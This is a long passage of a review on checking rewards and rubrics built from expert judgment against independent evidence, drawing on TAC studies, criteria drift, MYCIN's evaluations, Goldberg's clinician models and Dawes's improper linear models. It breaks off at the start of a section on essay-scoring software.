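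The known answers thus appear in the reward, the retrieval measures, the outside judges' instructions and the material that the experts saw. Still, Vanguard's experts didn't write those answers, and the rubric apparently helped the policy find documents that contain them. The result doesn't show that the experts' judgment was responsible, because no policy was trained on a rubric written without the experts, and any sensible four-item checklist might have done as well.

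The bigger difficulty is in finance, the field Vanguard cares about. The method is meant for fields where nobody can check a rewrite automatically. Without known answers, a builder would lose the retrieval term, which makes up at least 55% of the reward, and every outside check in the table. Only the comparison with the experts' labels would remain, and Bansal and colleagues warn against treating agreement with those labels as evidence of safety or fairness across groups of users.

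### Landing a spacecraft to one researcher's taste

Sometimes a builder has nothing except one person's preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure for this situation, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC. A trajectory is a record of what an AI system did from start to finish, such as one flight or one drive. A person looks at pairs of trajectories and says which is better, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by their total reward. TAC compares the two sets of rankings with Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation from 1945:

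TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of trajectory pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. TAC ranges from −1 to 1, and ranking pairs at random would score about 0. Suppose the reward matches the person on 12 of 15 pairs and reverses the other three. Then TAC is 9/15 = 0.60. If the reward ties those three pairs instead, TAC is 12/√(15 × 12) = 0.89.

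The 2025 paper calls the person a human stakeholder, but the formula works for anyone's preferences. Like kappa and the other agreement coefficients, it can't show which ranking is better.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether TAC helps people design rewards. They used Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight features, including distance from the pad, tilt, fuel use and crashing. One of the paper's authors acted as the domain expert, watched 148 pairs of unscored video clips, and picked the better flight in each pair.

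Eleven practitioners then tried to choose weights that matched the author's preferences. They saw 15 of the pairs and could change the weights as often as they liked. Five saw the total reward of each flight, and the other six saw those totals plus the TAC. The researchers trained policies on each participant's final reward and measured how often the craft put at least one leg on the pad.

The average landing rate was 0.63 for the group that saw TAC and 0.20 for the group that didn't. This criterion is independent of the preference labels, because the simulation determines whether a leg touches the pad. It is still related to the author's wishes, because the researchers had told everyone that the expert cared most about the pad. The result is about whether TAC helps practitioners build a reward for a goal they already know. The study didn't test whether the author's preferences match anyone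 else's.

With five people in one group and six in the other, the averages are also fragile. A single participant accounts for the whole 0.20.

| Participant saw TAC | Final TAC | Landing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% |
| No | 0.68 | 0% |
| No | 0.64 | 99% |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% |
| No | 0.61 | 0% |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% |
| No | 0.41 | 0% |
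| No | 0.24 | 0% |

Muslimani and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 from a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. If one more person in the group without TAC had produced a reliable lander, the difference would have been far from significant.

The individual results are more informative about agreement than the averages. All three rewards with a TAC below 0.5 failed completely. One of them awarded 20 points for crashing, the kind of error that a comparison with the expert's preferences should catch. Among rewards with a TAC above 0.6, landing rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and a reward with a TAC of 0.62 outperformed one with 0.73.

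The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the participants with two learning methods that fit the weights directly to the author's 148 labels. The learned rewards had TACs from 0.80 to 0.88, but policies trained on them landed on the pad only 70% of the time with one method and 50% with the other. The simulator's standard reward had a TAC of 0.62, but policies trained on it landed every time.

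A reward can match the expert's judgments better and still produce a policy that lands less often, for at least two reasons. First, the expert ranked failures as well as successes, for instance preferring a quick crash to a long hover that wasted fuel before an inevitable crash. Ranking such failures correctly raises a reward's TAC but doesn't improve the landing rate. Second, some rewards are hard to learn from. The participant with a TAC of 0.73 and a landing rate of 17% had set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. That describes the goal well enough, but a policy that hasn't yet landed safely gets no signal about how to improve. A poor landing rate may therefore be due as much to the training method as to how well the reward matches the expert's judgments.

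Researchers working with the racing game Gran Turismo 7 used ranked drives to teach a policy to drive timidly. Most of the learned rewards had a TAC of about −0.27, meaning they contradicted more of the preferences than they matched, yet the policy averaged 1.0 collisions, compared with 4.4 under the default reward. The learning method could adjust only two of the weights and apparently couldn't reproduce the ranking, but a bigger penalty for collisions was enough to change the driving.

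### People who changed their standards while grading

TAC takes the person's preferences as fixed, but *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of software practitioners, suggests that preferences often aren't fixed. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps a developer write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the developer edits them, and GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for a judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best fits those marks, and it displays a report card on how well the chosen checks fit.

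The report card uses the same grades that selected the checks, so it tends to overstate how well they work. In a separate test on information extracted from doctor-patient calls, Shankar and colleagues used 16 grades to select checks and then measured those checks on all 84 outputs. The checks caught only a third of the bad outputs.

Nine practitioners tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, mostly on extracting the names of well-known people and organizations from tweets. They needed criteria to grade, but grading repeatedly led them to revise those criteria. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift.

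Some of the drift came from participants adding criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of. In other cases, they kept a criterion but changed what it meant. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. Another had to work out whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it". One participant twice marked an output bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a judge that matched those two grades would have reproduced labels the participant didn't believe.

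Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since people were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep raising questions about old standards. But their evidence is thin, because the participants spent less than an hour on someone else's task. A developer who has heard from customers for a year may start with much firmer criteria.

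### Fixing the rules before collecting the labels

One safeguard against circular validation is to fix the rules before collecting the labels, so that nobody can adjust one to suit the other. Criteria drift makes this difficult, because rules written before anyone has read the outputs will miss unforeseen faults. If a grader's standard shifts halfway through, the early and late labels also follow different rules, and some of the resulting disagreement will be wrongly counted as the judge's error. But letting the rules and labels change together until they match is worse, because agreement will then be high whether or not the rules are any good.

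Using two batches of outputs mostly solves this. The rule author grades the first batch, revises the rubric as often as they like, and then freezes it. Graders then label the second batch without seeing the judge's scores. The first batch doesn't count as a test, however well the rubric fits it. Having people other than the rule author label the second batch would also reduce the circularity, which fresh outputs alone don't do.

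Reward models have a further problem because training changes the policy's outputs. If people discover their criteria by reading what a system produces, a rubric based on the untrained policy's answers may have no rule against exploits the policy learns later. Someone needs to grade outputs from late in training too, and be willing to revise the rubric. A related risk is that a rubric fits the graded sample but not the wider population of queries. Bansal and colleagues propose periodic re-grading by experts to address this, but they don't report doing any.

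It's also unclear whether drift moves a rubric toward stakeholder intent or away from it. The participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realized that the strict rule was silly, or they may have lowered their standards to fit what the model could do. Their grades look the same either way, so a researcher would have to give the lists to people who need them and see whether the extra entries cause trouble.

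Later work has mostly tried either to control changes in the criteria or to bring more people into writing them. RULERS, a system described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), locks the criteria into numbered versions that nobody can edit, makes the judge cite evidence for every score, and then adjusts the scores to resemble human ones. Because the versions are locked, it is clear which rules a set of labels tested. The adjustment relies on some human labels, so a fair test needs labels that weren't used for it.

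*PromptOps* (2026) addresses the opposite risk, that a judge left unchanged will stop matching what people intend as users and cases change. It treats recalibrating the judge as routine maintenance. This keeps the judge current, but each recalibration also moves its decisions closer to those of whoever supplies the new labels, including any bad habits they have picked up since the last one. *RubricCraft* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and audits the written criteria instead, which at least directs attention to the rules.

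In *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) object that a single person usually writes the criteria. Their tool lets a team propose changes, attach examples, see where members disagree and keep a history of the revisions. Before building it, they interviewed 10 people who had evaluated language models in teams. One recalled that the developers, given a list of requirements, "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". No agreement statistic would reveal this kind of drift, since a judge can score very well on the requirements that were kept. If the team members who write the criteria also supply the reference labels, the check is still circular.

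In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and lay users in nutrition and math teaching to write criteria before and after seeing a model's answers, and had five language models do the same. The experts wanted correct facts and protection against misconceptions, the lay users cared more about whether an answer was easy to use, and the language models wrote narrow procedural checks. All three groups changed their criteria after seeing the answers, which confirms the drift that Shankar and colleagues observed. Their criteria also became more alike, because all three began writing about features of the answers they had seen.

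Part of that convergence comes from reading the same answers, though it could look like growing agreement about what people want. If every answer leaves out the cost of a recommended diet, lay users may stop thinking about cost. Szymanski and colleagues propose involving experts, lay users and language models at different stages. For a reward model, it makes sense to ask lay users at least once before they see any outputs, and to keep what they write.

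## MYCIN: judging a medical program inside and outside Stanford

Bringing in graders from outside the team is an obvious remedy for circular validation. The builders of MYCIN, a medical program begun at Stanford in 1972, did this in three stages. They tested the program first with Stanford evaluators, then with a mixed panel, and finally with outsiders who didn't know a computer was involved.

MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before anyone had identified the organism. Its builders turned specialists' views into rules and then asked specialists whether the results were good. Reward models built from experts' rules raise the same problem, although MYCIN advised physicians and didn't train another system.

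The program stored its medical knowledge in if-then rules. *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter on the program's design, gives an example. If an unidentified organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of the rules came from the clinical experience of infectious disease specialists, and the team added information from published cases and hospital records.

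### Evaluators who knew about the computer

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through MYCIN, revising the rules whenever they found a problem. Two physicians on the project, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, were increasingly impressed. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe recall in *The Problem of Evaluation* (1984) that the team didn't think this praise was enough, so Shortliffe designed a formal test.

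| | First bacteremia study | Second bacteremia study | Meningitis study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 5 from Stanford | 5 from Stanford, 5 from elsewhere | 8 from elsewhere |
| Did they know about the computer? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cases | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Human prescribers for comparison | None | None | 9 |
| Cases in which most evaluators approved | About 75% | About 75% | 70% |

In the first study, each of the five evaluators ran one case through MYCIN and read printouts of the other 14. They complained that they couldn't get a feel for a patient from a list of questions and answers. They also seemed to hold the program to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant. Critics objected that all five worked where the program had been built.

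For the second study, the team recruited half the panel from other medical centers and replaced the printouts with copies of patients' charts. Everyone still knew the advice came from a computer, and one evaluator objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Some evaluators took more than a year to return their forms, despite a small payment.

Buchanan and Shortliffe give one approval figure for the Stanford evaluators and the outsiders combined. Overall approval held steady when outsiders made up half the panel, which is mildly reassuring. But the team had also refined the rules since the first study, so better advice may have offset stricter judging by the outsiders.

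Even a clear gap between the two groups would have been hard to interpret, because prescribing habits and bacterial resistance to particular drugs both vary by region. An outsider who rejected MYCIN's advice might have noticed a Stanford prejudice, or might have rejected a rule that was right for Stanford's patients.

### Hiding the program among nine prescribers

The team was discouraged by a second score of 75%, but had no idea how well a human specialist would have done. The third study, published in 1979, was designed to find out. Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, describe the procedure:

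1. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. They had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections.
2. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of the case. None had worked on MYCIN. The program received the same information.
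3. The team added the treatment that the patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.
4. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, received the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format. They wrote down their own choice of treatment, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

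This produced 80 ratings for each prescriber.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases approved by at least five of the eight evaluators | Cases in which treatment failed to cover a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
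| Faculty member 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, while the human prescribers scored between 30% and 62.5%. It beat the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80, and those could easily have come from one patient, because the ten prescribers made only about four different recommendations per case. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but that doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the best human. It is safer to conclude that its advice was about as acceptable as that of Stanford's specialists.

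MYCIN did not score higher when evaluators were blinded. Most evaluators approved its advice in 70% of cases, compared with about 75% in the earlier studies, where they knew the advice came from a computer. The meningitis cases may have been harder, and the evaluators were different people, so comparing the studies doesn't measure how much bias against computers affected the earlier ratings. To measure that, the team would have had to tell half of the evaluators which prescriptions were MYCIN's.

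The human prescribers' scores had more effect on how the team understood the result. The builders had thought that a majority of experts should approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients. None of the five faculty members won majority approval in more than 50% of cases. (Buchanan and Shortliffe say elsewhere that faculty reached 70–80% at best, which doesn't match the published results.) In *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, Chandrasekaran (1983) warned against the "superhuman human" fallacy of expecting a program to meet a standard that no human expert meets.

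### How much the eight evaluators agreed

Any two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. Evaluators accepted 53.5% of all prescriptions, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.18.

How often the evaluators agreed affects how much weight to give the claim that MYCIN matched the specialists. If they had agreed no more often than chance, every prescriber would have scored close to the average, and a poor program would have scored about as well as a professor. The ratings were more informative than that, because the student and the resident scored well below the faculty average of 55.5%. But one faculty member scored below the resident, so the panel's ratings were not very precise.

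In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, looked for a pattern in the disagreements. Neither a few odd cases or prescribers nor differences in the evaluators' strictness accounted for them. Letsinger saw slight signs of rival camps, but they explained little. Letsinger also found 37 ratings that contradicted an evaluator's other answers. In 15 of these, the evaluator rejected a prescription identical to their own. Some evaluators had apparently reacted to the dose, although they were told to judge only the choice of drug.

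Letsinger then scored each evaluator's own treatment choices by the ratings the other seven had given the same treatments. The evaluators averaged 69.9%, and half of them beat MYCIN. They may have had an unfair advantage, since they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing down their own. Nine of their 80 choices were not scored because they matched none of the prescriptions, and these unusual choices might have done badly. Still, the study gives no reason to think that MYCIN was better than the evaluators.

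### Should the source expert do the testing?

Programs like MYCIN became known as expert systems, and researchers began to write about how to test them. In *Validation of Expert Systems* (1987), O'Leary recommended comparing a program with the expert it was modeled on, to check that it had captured that person's expertise. Because this can introduce bias, O'Leary also recommended comparing the program with experts who had no stake in it.

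O'Leary reviewed six accounting and auditing prototypes. The builders of three compared the program with the expert it was based on, and in one of those three cases they used no other human expert. The evaluations were generally not blinded.

O'Leary wanted the additional experts to come from the same "school" as the original one, and advised against rival schools because their decisions might contradict the program's. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it excludes the people most likely to notice that the whole school is wrong. In the numerical model given earlier, an outside rater who shared enough of the author's slant preferred the slanted reward to the clean one. A rival may be the one who is mistaken, so a contradiction is a reason to look for further evidence before judging the program.

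In *Expert system verification and validation*, O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) more bluntly dismiss the practice of having the source expert "sign off" on a program. They write that a signature may be convenient if someone sues, but "whether it validates a system is very debatable". They also repeat a distinction from earlier work, in which verification means building the system right and validation means building the right system. Checking a reward model against its rule author's labels is mostly verification in this sense.

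They also warn that the expert may be wrong. One of the two had worked on a personnel selection system whose results differed from the expert's past decisions in several test cases. The expert had missed or misread something in those cases, and the program gained credibility. The developers found the errors only because they went back to the cases instead of treating the expert's decisions as final.

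O'Keefe and O'Leary favor blinded comparisons like the MYCIN meningitis study for many systems, because outside experts can then criticize both the program and the human. But the evaluators' time is expensive, and someone has to rewrite every answer in a common format, so builders normally run such a test once, shortly before release. Testing only once is awkward for a reward model, because its policy's outputs keep changing during training.

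By these standards the MYCIN team did well. Its eight evaluators had no stake in the program, and blinding kept them from knowingly favoring or penalizing it. But they were specialists in the same field, and all had published on meningitis. MYCIN's rules drew partly on the medical literature, so some evaluators may have helped write the papers behind the rules. Blinding can't remove this overlap, because an evaluator who shares the rules' assumptions will approve of the advice without knowing its source.

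### Approval and the patient's infection

For the last column of the results table, Yu and colleagues checked whether each prescription would have worked against the organism that hospital staff eventually identified in each treatable case. All of MYCIN's prescriptions would have worked, yet the evaluators rejected 35% of them.

In three cases MYCIN failed to win a majority because it recommended penicillin alone. For one patient, four evaluators also chose penicillin, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Their objection was reasonable, because a second drug protects the patient if the first guess about the organism is wrong, but it also adds side effects. So the ratings partly reflected how much caution each specialist preferred, and patients might have views about that too.

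At least one rejection seems to reflect worse on the evaluators than on MYCIN. In one case, most of the panel agreed with MYCIN's choice of drugs against tuberculosis, but two evaluators called it unacceptable. This was probably the patient who turned out to have tuberculosis. If so, two national experts rejected the treatment the patient needed.

Coverage of the organism is a poor criterion on its own, because prescribing several powerful drugs to everyone would satisfy it. The county hospital's physicians covered every treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of those. A policy rewarded only for coverage would soon learn to prescribe everything. Ten cases are also too few to establish safety. A program that failed one patient in ten would have no failures in ten cases about 35% of the time.

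Buchanan and Shortliffe decided against judging MYCIN's advice by what eventually happened to the patient. A patient might have a rare organism that no reasonable physician would have suspected, and some patients die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one. They therefore counted the advice as correct whenever it matched the experts' opinion, even when later events proved both wrong.

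These are good reasons not to judge advice by one patient's outcome, but they are much weaker reasons not to compare outcomes across hundreds of patients, where most of the luck would average out. Yu and colleagues could not have made that comparison in the meningitis study, because its cases came from old records and nobody had been treated on MYCIN's advice. They left the program's effect on patient care to later research.

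Testing predictions against outcomes can be circular too. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a bank that withdraws financial support from a company after the bank's expert predicts that the company will do badly. If the company is struggling a year later, the prediction looks accurate, but the loss of support may have caused the trouble.

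## Statistical models of clinicians tested against diagnoses

A few years before the MYCIN studies, psychologists built a much simpler model of an expert by fitting a formula to a clinician's judgments of patients. They tested both the clinician and the formula against the diagnoses that hospitals had recorded, rather than against expert approval. The formula was usually slightly more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

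This technique is called judgmental bootstrapping. It turns an expert's rules into a formula by regressing the expert's forecasts on the information the expert used (Armstrong, 2001, *Judgmental Bootstrapping*). A reward model trained on an expert's scores copies the expert in much the same way, so these studies are relevant to whether such a copy can outperform the expert.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

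Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The data covered 861 psychiatric patients whose recorded diagnosis was clearly either psychosis or neurosis, about half in each group. Every patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that gives a profile of 11 scores. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate each profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

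For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁·score₁ + b₂·score₂ + … + b₁₁·score₁₁

Goldberg chose the weights that best reproduced that clinician's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to fit them, so he could later test the clinician and the formula against the diagnoses on equal terms.

| Source of the rating | Correlation with the recorded diagnosis |
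|---|---|
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |
| Average clinician | 0.28 |
| Average formula fitted to one clinician | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the mean rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.33 |
| Mean rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate formula fitted to one clinician | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The formula was more accurate than its clinician in 25 of 29 cases (86%), and the two were nearly tied in the other four. The result mostly held on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, they were more accurate in 86% of the comparisons. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles, the figure was 72%.

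The average gain was only 0.03, and neither clinicians nor formulas were very accurate. Still, any gain is surprising, because each formula was fitted to a clinician's opinions without using any correct answers.

### Why the copy can beat the original

Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, so they may rate the same profile differently on different days. These differences have nothing to do with the patient and can only reduce accuracy. A formula fitted to hundreds of a clinician's ratings captures the weight they usually give each score and applies it the same way every time.

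The lens-model equation, named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model of judgment, makes this precise:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the clinician's validity, the correlation between their ratings and the diagnoses.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best weighted sum of the test scores. It measures how predictable the diagnoses are.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the formula fitted to them. It measures how well the formula agrees with its clinician.
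- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. It is 1 if the clinician weights the scores in the way that best predicts the diagnoses.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the clinician notices something true about patients that a weighted sum misses.

A formula reproduces its own outputs exactly, so replacing the clinician with the formula sets Rₛ to 1. The second term becomes zero, and the formula's validity is G·Rₑ.

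In Goldberg's data, the averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. For a clinician with exactly these values, the formula's validity would be 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The clinician's own validity would be 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24 from the first term plus 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05 from the second, or 0.29 in all. The formula would therefore predict the diagnoses better than the clinician does, even though it correlates only 0.77 with the clinician's judgments.

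The clinician loses 0.07 by departing from the formula but regains 0.05 because some of the departures are perceptive. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, identified part of what the clinicians were noticing, which is that one extreme score on a scale associated with psychosis can be more informative than two moderate ones, even when the average is the same. A weighted sum treats the two profiles alike if the scales have equal weights. Adding this kind of rule to the best simple formula raised its correlation with the diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46 in one test and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another.

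Most rubrics are weighted sums too, so they can fail to capture the same kind of expertise. A physician may think one dangerous error ruins an otherwise excellent answer, but a rubric that adds up points will let the answer's other merits offset the error unless someone writes in an exception.

### What this means for a reward built from an expert

Goldberg's result is a good argument for building rewards from experts' judgments. The reward may be more accurate than the expert, and it can score far more outputs than any expert could read.

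However, the advantage may be smaller in training than in diagnosis. A clinician's random error can change a patient's diagnosis, but a policy learns from many thousands of scores, and random errors in them partly cancel out. A language-model judge can also be inconsistent in ways a fixed formula can't.

The diagnoses show that the formula's departures from the clinician's ratings slightly improved accuracy overall. A builder who took those ratings as correct would miss this improvement and see the formula's correlation of 0.77 with them as a shortfall. The builder might then spend months trying to raise the correlation by making the formula reproduce the clinician's lapses.

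Agreement also does not show whether the expert's policy is good. Suppose a second clinician is just as predictable, with Rₛ at 0.77, but weights the scores badly, so that G is 0.30. The formula for that clinician has a validity of 0.30 × 0.46 = 0.14, less than half that of the first clinician's formula, although both formulas agree equally well with their clinicians.

Mistaken weights lowered the validity of the judgments made by Goldberg's clinicians much more than inconsistency did. Removing the inconsistency raised the average validity from 0.28 to 0.31, while the best weights would have raised it to 0.46. The fitted formulas copied the mistaken weights, and nobody could have measured the lost validity without the diagnoses. Removing all the noise from the earlier numerical model also left the slant in place.

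Using several experts removes some of these errors. The mean rating of all 29 clinicians had a validity of 0.35, higher than the average for formulas fitted to individual clinicians, and a formula fitted to that mean did slightly worse. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula mainly discarded useful judgment. But Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will contain the same error.

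Goldberg also found no dependable way to identify the best clinician without the diagnoses. How well a formula fitted its clinician was unrelated to the clinician's accuracy. Clinicians who resembled the group average had formulas about as good as the average. Those who differed from it had formulas that were either much better or much worse, so excluding them would have removed some of the best formulas along with the worst.

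*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a more extreme case, a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded a number of features and rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients eventually died, and the ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. A formula fitted to the ratings would have had little of value to copy. But when the researcher, Hillel Einhorn, fitted a formula to survival time instead, the features the doctors had coded did predict it, so the doctors had identified the right features but combined them badly.

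A builder could apply this to a rubric by having experts score each item and using measured outcomes to set the weights. This requires outcomes for at least some cases, and many projects have none.

### Random weights did about as well

Dawes questioned how much of the formulas' success came from the clinicians' policies. If a formula works because it preserves an expert's wisdom, the expert's weights should predict better than random ones. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this on five data sets, including Goldberg's. They put the variables on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should count for or against the outcome, then drew 10,000 random sets of weights for each data set.

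| What people had to predict | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
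| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses by a rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in all five cases. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which factors to look at and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. The exact weights often matter little because different weighted sums tend to rank cases similarly. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80.

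When a rubric predicts well, that doesn't show that its author chose the weights well. It takes little work to check this by comparing the rubric with a version that weights the same items equally. In the Vanguard project, this might have shown whether the unequal weights improved the rubric's predictions.

A policy, however, changes its outputs to earn more reward, whereas Goldberg's patients had already completed their questionnaires and could not change their answers to suit a formula. Two rewards that rank the policy's current answers almost identically may therefore lead it to different outputs, especially if one gives heavy weight to something easy to fake.

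### Later evidence

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that formulas beat their judges. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the firms on average, compared with 72% for the formulas fitted to them, and 77% of the officers beat their formulas. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and refitted the formulas. This time 72% of the formulas won. The result evidently depended on a technical choice that nobody could have checked by asking the loan officers. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, with no formula at all, was right 80% of the time.)

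One of several later reviews, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The judges' average validity was 0.55, compared with an estimated 0.64 for their formulas. The formulas' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and when the judges were less consistent and less expert. These estimates come from the lens-model equation rather than from tests on new cases, so they may be somewhat generous. The journal version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

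Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, note that a 1981 review by Colin Camerer also found that the method works across many types of task, but that the review included laboratory exercises. They restricted their analysis to 52 more realistic tasks and found an average gain of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). They count 42 tasks in which the formula was more accurate, but their task-by-task results show 35, with 11 in which it was less accurate and six in which the difference rounds to zero.

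The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10. Reward builders mostly copy experts, so on this evidence they should expect at most that replacing an expert with a formula usually loses little accuracy and sometimes gains a little.

### The diagnosis was a clinical judgment too

Goldberg's criterion has its own weakness, because the recorded diagnosis was the opinion of the staff who treated the patient. Ganzach explains that the staff relied mainly on the patient's past and present behavior, but also somewhat on psychological tests. They had the MMPI results when they diagnosed 469 of the 861 patients, and didn't have them for 300. It isn't known whether they had them for the other 92.

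Personnel psychologists call this problem criterion contamination. If the staff used the test, then predicting their diagnosis partly means predicting how other clinicians read the same profile. Goldberg reported results separately for seven samples of patients, so readers can check whether this affected the results.

| Did the staff have the test results? | Patients | Average clinician | Average formula |
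|---|---|---|---|
| No | 77 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| No | 42 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| No | 181 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Yes | 103 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Yes | 166 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Yes | 200 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Unknown | 92 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The formula did better in all three contaminated samples, where the staff had seen the test. It also did better in two of the three clean samples, where they hadn't, but did worse in the largest. Weighted by sample size, the formula's average advantage is about 0.04 in the contaminated samples and −0.02 in the clean ones. The samples are small and came from different places, so contamination may not explain the difference. But Goldberg's data give little support for the formula's superiority once the patients with contaminated diagnoses are left out.

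The general finding has better support because other studies used outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as bankruptcies, stock prices and sales. Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of 0.08 across 33 tasks with objective criteria. The gain was 0.03 across the tasks with subjective criteria, but four tasks are too few for a useful comparison.

Dawes considered a related objection, that grades and diagnoses are short-term measures and that experts might be better at predicting what matters in the long run. He replied that there was no reason to expect this and that critics had had 25 years to find an example. This is a fair answer to the claim that experts would do better than the formulas in the long run, but it doesn't show that either can predict long-term results, such as whether a patient recovers after treatment based on the diagnosis.

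## Automated essay scoring and its human raters

Essay-scoring software, like Goldberg's formulas, fits a weighted sum to people's judgments. The best-documented example is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999. ETS runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school. ETS researchers have checked e-rater against human raters many times and have also looked for evidence that doesn't come from the raters.

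### How e-rater learns to grade

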